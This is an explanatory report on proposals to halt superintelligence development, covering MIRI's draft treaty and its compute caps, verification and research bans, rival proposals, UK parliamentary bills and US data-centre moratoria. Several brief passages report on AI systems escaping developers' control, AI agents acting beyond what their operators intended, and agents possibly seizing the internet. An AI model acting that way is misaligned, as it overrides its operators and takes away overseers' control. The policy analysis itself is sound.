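The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence without specifying which governments should impose it or how. A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, cofounded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a draft treaty that specified both. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop general AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. They admit that the political will for this does not exist, and offer the text as a goal for negotiators to work toward in stages.

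Under Article I, each country would promise not to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. It would also have to forbid "activities that materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows how close to ASI a developer can safely get.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which no inspector could test. It therefore presumes that any unauthorized training above the treaty's compute limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so in most cases inspectors would only have to count the computing operations used in training.

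The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The main cap is a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the American bills, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms will have made each operation more useful by the time a treaty takes effect.

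An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate inspections and could authorize larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. In an emergency, the head of that body could lower the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either country could therefore block the thresholds from being permanently raised or lowered.

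### One small model under the treaty

Suppose a developer wants to train a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token of text. That is 6 × 7 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^10 operations per token, so the legal treatment depends on how much text the developer uses.

With 200 billion tokens, the run takes 8.4 × 10^21 operations. That is below the lower threshold, so the developer could go ahead without telling anyone. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, chips widely used for AI, would finish the run in about six days.

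With 2 trillion tokens, the training run takes 8.4 × 10^22 operations and needs approval. The developer's government would report it to the technical body in advance and give its staff access to all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list, and each would have to consent in writing. If the model later showed worrying abilities, the technical body could order a pause.

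With 30 trillion tokens, the run takes 1.26 × 10^24 operations and would be illegal, even though the model would be the same size. Training Heron, the hypothetical frontier model from earlier sections, would take about 170 times as many operations as the cap allows.

The treaty would not require anyone to register 16 H100s, so a developer could use them to train the model in the middle case secretly in about two months. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because models trained with around 10^22 operations have so far seemed harmless. Reaching the 10^24 cap on 16 chips would take two years, which they think is impractical enough.

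### Monitoring chips and researchers

Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups and submit a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Private owners could keep their chips, though a small company might have to house them in someone else's data center and use them remotely.

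Inspectors would then have to find out what the registered chips were doing. They could stay on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the work an operator had declared. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training by 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors still could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Monitoring devices built into the chips might eventually replace many inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect secure ones to take another two to five years to develop.

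New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but it already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States. The drafters suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

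The limits on research are the most contentious part of the draft. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, in four years a training run at the cap could produce a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10^25 operations today (3^4 = 81), and the cap would no longer keep AI from advancing. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing any research the technical body prohibited. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

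To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials could probably monitor that many people, but they might not detect new ideas, because a researcher with a notebook and a small, legal number of chips can do useful work on algorithms without leaving much evidence.

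In the United States, the research ban would also face a constitutional challenge. The drafters cite as precedent the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. The courts never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish the design of the hydrogen bomb. The objection that the Center for AI Policy's model bill was a prior restraint would apply more strongly to a law against publishing mathematics.

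### Countries that stay out

By default, members could not sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the treaty. They would also need authorization to sell those countries any other chip made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced process, including the processors in most phones and laptops. Few governments would accept these restrictions for long, so countries outside the treaty would have a strong incentive to join.

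Members would also promise to help, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" to stop a non-member from developing superintelligence. These would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. That phrase is broad enough to include sabotage or air strikes. Enforcing the treaty could therefore lead to war, and its supporters have to argue that this risk is smaller than the risk of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

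The drafters rely heavily on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, North Korea left, and all four built nuclear weapons. Most people still consider it a success, because there might be far more nuclear states without it. But Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, so by their standard an AI treaty would have to work much better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

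### Looser proposals

PauseAI's proposal has a similar structure but is much less detailed. It would require developers to guarantee the safety of general AI systems trained with more than about 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's cap. An international agency would decide whether a developer had met this requirement.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a conditional treaty in 2025. It would allow development above a compute threshold, subject to audits of the model, its security and the company's management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Governments could sign the treaty without agreeing that superintelligence is near. But the pause would depend on auditors recognizing the danger in time, which Scher and colleagues think nobody can reliably do.

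ControlAI, a British campaign group, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan would start with national laws that ban superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, and systems able to escape their developers' control, backed by licenses for large models. An international commission and a treaty would follow. The first phase is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.

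A group of politicians and scientists presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It concerned the uses and behaviors of AI rather than training. More than 200 people had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and a former president of Colombia, according to Mezha's *Експерти закликали світові уряди визначити "червоні лінії" для використання штучного інтелекту*. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a list of prohibited practices, independent verification and an international body. They left the list to governments but gave examples, including AI that launches nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that people cannot shut down.

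| Proposal | Trigger | Limit | Verifier | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Treaty takes effect | No training above 10^24 operations, approval above 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body | When the danger has passed, with no set date |
| PauseAI | Plan to train a general system above about 10^25 operations | No training without a guarantee of safety | International agency | System by system, once safety is guaranteed |
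| Existential Risk Observatory | Auditors find an unacceptable risk above a compute threshold | Pause in development | Network of AI safety institutes | When the institutes accept the risk |
| *A Narrow Path* | National laws take effect | Bans on superintelligence and its precursors, licenses for large models | National regulators, later an international commission | First phase designed to last 20 years |
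| Red lines call | A use or behavior on an agreed list | Left to governments | Independent international body | Not specified |

### How a treaty would end

Most of these proposals describe in detail how a halt would start but say little about how it would end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting MIRI's restrictions once AI safety researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can control misuse. The 2025 statement similarly requires scientific consensus, but it also requires public buy-in. The United States and China would each have a veto over raising the cap, so either could keep the halt in place even if the other thought the danger had passed.

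Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how agreements on arms, climate and the ozone layer dealt with this problem, including START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. None of them sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

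START had a term of 15 years, which the parties could extend by five years at a time. Either could leave sooner on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Finke recommends that an AI treaty also have a fixed term and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Governments would create an organization at the start, and when the term ended it would specify the conditions for safe development. That would give experts time to work out what safety requires, but governments would sign without knowing what conditions they would later have to meet.

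Finke wants to raise the compute cap gradually instead of ending the agreement all at once. This is sensible because a fixed end date gives companies a reason to stockpile chips and prepare for one very large training run, the overhang that critics of the 2023 letter warned about. His version would only slow AI down, because he assumes a cap on compute alone, and better algorithms and data would keep improving models throughout the term.

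An expert council could decide when to raise the cap, but Finke sees a problem with asking it to estimate the probability of human extinction. Governments might weigh the risks differently or be more or less cautious than the council, and they would resent losing control of the decision. He therefore considers asking the council narrower technical questions, such as whether developers can prove that a system meets a safety requirement. These questions are easier to judge, but a company with billions at stake would try to satisfy their wording without making its system safe.

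Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not solve the problem either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that lacks one, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Governments may refuse to sign a treaty they cannot leave, or they may sign it and cheat.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest builder has taken to complete a frontier data center. This would give members time to respond if a country outside the treaty started catching up. Four months looks short if the member that wants to leave already has the data center. A data center with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 12 days, so the other members would have little more than the notice period to persuade that member to stay. MIRI's draft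 addresses the risk that a country builds up its chip industry as a member and then leaves. It would let the Executive Council cap chip production, and would require the council's consensus before anyone transferred chip-making equipment.

### Would a halt hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to any halt is that the country that stops will fall behind one that doesn't. This is largely right for a national halt. Finke puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Sanders's bills try to address this with export controls on chips. The treaty drafters argue that both countries must stop together, in which case one would fall behind only if the other cheated.

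How tempting it is to cheat depends on how dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 1 if it secretly builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, and loses 4 if the system kills everyone, including its own people. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, cheating on a rival that keeps the treaty is worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5

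A selfish government would cheat. Now suppose that inspectors catch half of all cheaters before they finish, and that being caught costs 1 in sanctions and lost trade. The expected value falls to

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25

and cheating no longer pays. If the government puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent instead, the gain disappears even without inspectors. But a leader who thinks the risk is negligible will be tempted unless detection is very likely or the sanctions are severe. A government that believes its rival is already cheating has another reason to race, since it faces the catastrophe whether or not it complies. Inspectors therefore have to reassure honest members as well as catch dishonest ones.

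How easily intelligence agencies could find a secret project depends on its size. Scher and colleagues think agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 H100s, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and say that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden chips would pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in 12 days. But a 10^26 FLOP run would take those chips more than three years, and even 10,000 chips would need about four months. Verification would therefore probably catch secret training of a large frontier model, but could easily miss a run several times over the cap. Missing such runs would be tolerable as long as algorithms did not improve, so the treaty depends on its research ban, which is the hardest part to verify.

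One assumption behind the draft has also become doubtful. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, described frontier models as contributing to the design of their own successors. If so, a registered data center running a permitted model could be doing forbidden research. Inspectors would have to find out what the model was working on, which Scher and colleagues concede is much harder than detecting a training run.

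Supporters of a treaty reply that a lead is worth nothing if the winner cannot control what it builds. *Persuasion*'s "We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence" makes this argument and cites the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast the danger is growing. The same example could also persuade a defense ministry to get the next model first. Officials seem to have accepted that AI is powerful, which makes a government want it, much sooner than they accepted the reason to stop, which is that nobody can control it.

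The treaty would also require the United States to give up more than China. MIRI's drafters admit that the United States would give up its lead. Chinese inspectors would work in American data centers, and sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, so Washington could no longer withhold its best chips from China as it does now. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened those restrictions on 16 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips. If he is right, the United States could stop for longer without losing its lead than the seven-month gap between models suggests. Bessent instead concluded that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

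The objection is strong against a long halt by one country and weaker against a verified treaty. But the treaty could work only if both governments feared superintelligence more than they feared each other, and in late 2026 neither was acting that way.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

People inside AI companies asked for a slowdown before most governments took up the issue. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that urged Washington to regulate AI and slow its advance. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in an essay. He promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. He also warned that AI agents acting together might seize the internet in six to twelve months if companies did not invest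 more in safeguards. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace development and called a roughly 10 percent chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade unacceptable, according to an Indian Express column. Some observers suspected the two men of wanting rules that smaller rivals could not afford.

Amodei made more modest requests when he and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. He asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better ways to verify what models can do, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). None of these measures would stop a training run, but a treaty to halt AI would need much of the same testing, verification and reporting.

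The United States rejected even that direction. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he would not stifle the technology. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that Washington "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", as Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reported. He saw no reason to pause development and urged each country to regulate for itself. He used "superintelligence" to mean frontier AI in general, as the administration had begun to do, so he was rejecting international control of systems that already existed.

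China sounded more open to international rules. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, and its foreign ministry wanted the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026) reported that Fu also urged countries to promote open-source models. Promoting them would be hard to combine with a halt, since nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. MIRI's draft does not try to recall models already released and limits only further training.

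Other governments went further than either country but did not call for a pause. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Its 22 initial signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They called for compulsory testing before deployment, shared reports of serious incidents, and work toward an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crossed defined capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

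The organizers of the call for international AI oversight chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb hoped that the United States and China would eventually join, which a demand to stop would have made less likely. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call, but it is not binding and contains no thresholds.

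Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He told the news agency AWP, in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that the European Union and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and that prison terms for executives would soon end reckless behavior. Enforcement would probably be faster, and it would punish a company whose AI agents broke into someone's computers, but it would do little about one that trained a dangerous model legally.

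### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House the day after the Security Council briefing. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

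A warning channel needs much less trust than a treaty, but even that is difficult to set up. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He also thought China was near enough to the lead to believe it could catch up, which makes limits harder to negotiate.

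On 19 November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is the closest the talks have come to one of the red lines that campaigners wanted by the end of 2026. It limits how armies use AI but does not restrict what companies can train.

At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados four days later, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*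 found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

No government appears to have proposed a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and Britain has promised to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027.

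## Calls for a superintelligence ban in the British and other parliaments

Some legislators have asked their governments to seek an international halt to superintelligence development. The best-known requests come from Britain, where ControlAI, the group behind *A Narrow Path*, has lobbied politicians since 2024. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, debated an international moratorium in January 2026, and a member of the House of Commons introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that September. The government supported neither the moratorium nor the bill.

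### What the members signed

ControlAI asks politicians for a meeting, usually without an introduction, explains the risk to them in person, and then asks them to sign a short statement. It says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. By 5 May 2026 the British campaign had 125 signatories, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. The signatories therefore included about 7 percent of the 650 MPs. Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 125 at the end of July.

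Those 125 people did not all ask for a ban, since a member who wanted only compulsory safety tests could have signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. The statement warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which Labour made before winning the 2024 election.

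A letter of 11 September 2026 is a better measure of support for a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, asking the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill against superintelligence and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They came from several parties and included Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. However, more than nine in ten members of the two houses did not sign.

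Simon Guy Woolley started a petition to Parliament for a global ban, which had 63 signatures at one count. The government responds to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and MPs consider them for debate at 100,000.

### The Lords debate on a moratorium

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had for "an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI". He thanked ControlAI for its support, according to the official record reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Three weeks earlier Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, had led a debate on keeping advanced AI controllable, citing a warning from the head of the security service MI5 about systems that might evade human oversight.

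He recommended the approach of the Warnock committee, whose 1984 report led Parliament to ban research on human embryos more than 14 days old and license research on younger ones. The embryo law is a good precedent in one way, because Parliament set the limit decades before scientists could keep an embryo alive that long in a laboratory. But nobody can measure how close a model is to superintelligence as easily as they can count an embryo's age in days. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) that a Lords committee had recommended the same approach eight years earlier and that nobody had followed it.

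The Bishop of Hereford urged the government to support a moratorium, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Hereford speaks in debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI* (2026). Another peer, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States under President Trump would neither regulate AI nor help others do so. This seems to be the most serious objection anyone raised, and US statements at the UN that autumn supported it.

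Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Her argument is a reasonable objection to Britain stopping alone, but a poor answer to Hunt, who had asked about a moratorium that would also bind Britain's competitors.

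The House did not vote, because Hunt had used a question for short debate, which ends with the minister's reply and leaves no motion to vote on. MPs had debated AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where nobody can call a vote either.

Ministers also answered shorter questions on superintelligence that winter. On 26 January the government replied that people still disputed how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it. On 3 February Lord Leong said the government would "legislate where necessary", but carefully and "without stifling innovation", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026).

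### What Sobel's bill would forbid

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that pursuing superintelligence should be illegal. On 8 September 2026 he introduced a bill to ban it. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Unlike most definitions, this one does not require the system to be cleverer than humans in most fields. A court that read it broadly might apply it to a hacking tool that could shut down police communications.

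Developing such a system, or helping to develop one, would be a crime if done intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. So would deploying or operating one. The bill also restricts three kinds of "precursor" to such a system.

- Resources: the Home Secretary would have to list computing power as a precursor, and could require large suppliers to record who was using it and why.
- Skills: these are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, where the AI does it with little human direction.
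- Accelerants: the Home Secretary would have to list automated AI research, which is close to what others call recursive self-improvement. Doing it intentionally would be a crime in itself.

The bill contains no compute threshold, so a model's size would not make it illegal. Suppose a London company trained Heron, the hypothetical frontier model from earlier sections. Heron would probably be better at hacking than the company's previous model, simply because it was better at programming. Under section 8, a court would then presume that the company had run a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence. To convict, the court would still have to find that a reasonable developer would have stopped or taken more care.

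That would depend largely on precautions the Home Secretary would set by regulation, including filtering dangerous material out of the training data. If the company ignored them, the court could treat that as enough evidence of recklessness. Depending on how strict the Home Secretary made the regulations, the bill could amount to a set of rules for careful training or stop nearly all work on general frontier models.

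The bill treats deliberate work on the listed skills much more harshly. A British security firm would be "facilitating" superintelligence under section 7 if it trained an AI to break into computers and meant to improve that skill materially, even if the purpose was to help clients find their own weaknesses. The bill expressly rules out good intentions as a defense. It also binds the Crown, so the intelligence agencies would presumably have to stop similar work. Few governments would accept that while other countries continued.

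The clause on automated research has the opposite problem, because AI research would count as automated only if a person had not specified or approved the goals, designs or methods before each important stage. A company could stay legal by having an employee approve whatever its AI proposed. For the skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such rule for automated research, where meaningless approval is most likely.

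An individual who broke the main ban could go to prison for life, a harsher maximum than in the Sanders and Casar bill. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with further daily fines if the offense continued. A company with a turnover of £50 billion could owe £5 billion, and then almost £7 million a day. The court would also have to confiscate the model and normally order its destruction.

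The Home Secretary could send inspectors into data centers and suspend an activity on reasonable suspicion. Emergency directions could last up to six months, be renewed, and apply even to a developer that had broken no rule. The ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it, so only a later Act could end it.

The bill would not apply to work carried out wholly abroad. If Google DeepMind's staff in London did a substantial part of the technical work on a model trained in American data centers, the bill would apply, but the company could move those staff abroad. For this reason the bill would also require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. A British ban would do little by itself to delay superintelligence. It would be useful because it would show other governments that a country with a leading laboratory was willing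 to go first, but Britain would lose a great deal if none followed.

### What a backbencher can obtain

The government decides what MPs discuss in the Commons on most days. Backbenchers, who are MPs other than ministers and opposition spokespeople, have to use the remaining time to raise their own subjects.

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher ten minutes to argue for a new law. An opponent may speak for the same time, and the House then decides whether the bill can be introduced. The House allowed Sobel's bill, though it is unclear whether anyone forced a vote. A vote in favour would be weak evidence of support for the bill, because MPs often allow the introduction of bills they would never pass.

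The Commons scheduled the next stage of Sobel's bill, second reading, for 13 November 2026. This is the first debate on whether a bill should become law. Private members' bills normally get 13 Fridays in a session, and those of MPs who won places in a ballot come first. Bills lower on the list rarely get any debate, and if a bill's turn comes after debating time has run out, one member can block it by shouting "object". It is unclear what happened to Sobel's bill that day. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had described it as unlikely to get much further without the government's support.

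The government was never likely to support the bill. On the day Sobel introduced it, the government said a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

An amendment can achieve more than a backbencher's own bill because it changes a bill that the government wants to pass. If both houses accept the amendment, it becomes law with the rest of the bill, whereas a signature commits a member to nothing in Parliament and a debate only makes a minister state a position. The government usually has a majority in the Commons but not in the Lords, so peers can sometimes insert a clause that ministers dislike, although MPs can remove it.

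ControlAI's supporters have sought an emergency power rather than a ban. More than ten MPs backed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centers during an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* pointed out that the amendment could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. In September Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords, in an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

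The government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a fair criticism of a national ban, but it is less convincing against a power to switch off a British data center from which a system is attacking British hospitals. It is unclear whether either house voted on the amendments.

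Backbenchers also sit on select committees, which question witnesses and publish recommendations. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report calling for an AI safety bill in the next session of Parliament. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training and prohibit the deployment of unsafe systems. Ministers do not have to follow the recommendation, but by convention they have to reply to it. It falls well short of Sobel's ban, which is why a government might adopt it.

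### The Prime Minister's alternative

Ministers came to accept much of what the campaigners said about the danger. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs about several cases that summer in which AI agents had acted beyond what their operators intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He calls this "a dangerous tipping point" in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

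Sobel's bill would make much of that research a crime. Burnham instead proposed an international agreement on four "guardrails", none of which is a ban: human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good purposes. He hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If human control became a binding condition for training, the compact could stop some of the research that Sobel's bill would outlaw. But Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and an agreement he would sign is unlikely to stop any of that research.

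### Canada, Germany and the European Union

The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* goes further than the British one by asking for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. It begins with protecting Germans but then says Canada should negotiate the regime, so ControlAI seems to have adapted it from a Canadian text without checking it. It names one supporter, Matthias David Mieves.

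ControlAI's private briefings leave no parliamentary record, so they do not show whether the Canadian or German parliament has considered a ban. Members of either parliament may have held hearings or presented petitions that ControlAI does not mention.

Members of the European Parliament have less power to propose a ban than Sobel had, because under the EU treaties only the European Commission can introduce most laws. A majority of the Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons. The Parliament helped write the EU's AI Act of 2024, which prohibits certain uses of AI, such as some forms of social scoring. The Act also lets the Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model, but it sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

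## Moratoria on building AI data centers

Alex Sobel's bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in Britain, and courts would have to decide which research that covered. Some American politicians have tried the less direct approach of stopping companies from building the data centers where they train and run AI. Inspectors can find a construction site much more easily than forbidden research. By the end of November 2026, this approach had got further in the United States than any attempt to halt AI research. Two state legislatures had passed moratoria on large data centers, New York's governor had imposed one, and local voters had favored limits in 40 of 41 ballot measures on a single day. But the people behind these decisions mostly cited electricity bills and water, not the risk of losing control of AI.

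### The federal moratorium bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) would halt building and upgrading at any site that develops or runs AI "at scale", and at any site above 20 megawatts with dense server racks or liquid cooling. The bill treats neighboring sites under common control as one site, so a company could not avoid the moratorium by splitting a campus among subsidiaries. However, a company might be able to stay under the power threshold by putting a 19-megawatt building in each of ten towns. The moratorium would then cover a building only if it developed or ran AI "at scale".

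The bill's findings are mostly about AI rather than data centers. They quote the 2023 letter, the 2025 statement on superintelligence, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Only one of the 16 findings mentions how much electricity a data center uses. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the bill with Sanders. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), the bill's purpose is to slow AI development so that democratic government can catch up.

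Congress would have to meet the bill's list of conditions before expressly ending the moratorium. It could meet some with ordinary legislation, such as by requiring federal review of AI products before release or ending subsidies for data centers. Others depend on results that no legislature can guarantee. Congress would have to adopt policies "to prevent job displacement" by AI and ensure that no new data center made climate change worse. If Congress took those conditions literally, the moratorium might never end.

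Under the export ban, a country could buy American hardware for AI data centers only if it had laws comparable to those that Congress must pass before lifting the moratorium. Copying the American moratorium would not be enough, because the country would also need product approval, protections for workers and the other required laws. The United States itself would not meet this test on the day the bill took effect, and probably no other country would either. American chip companies would immediately lose most of their customers for new AI hardware, at home and abroad. The export ban has no end date, so it would continue after construction resumed.

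The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, says the export ban is meant to promote "global AI safety coordination". The ban would put real pressure on countries that depend on American chips. It would also give China, which already wants to make its own chips, another reason to develop them faster.

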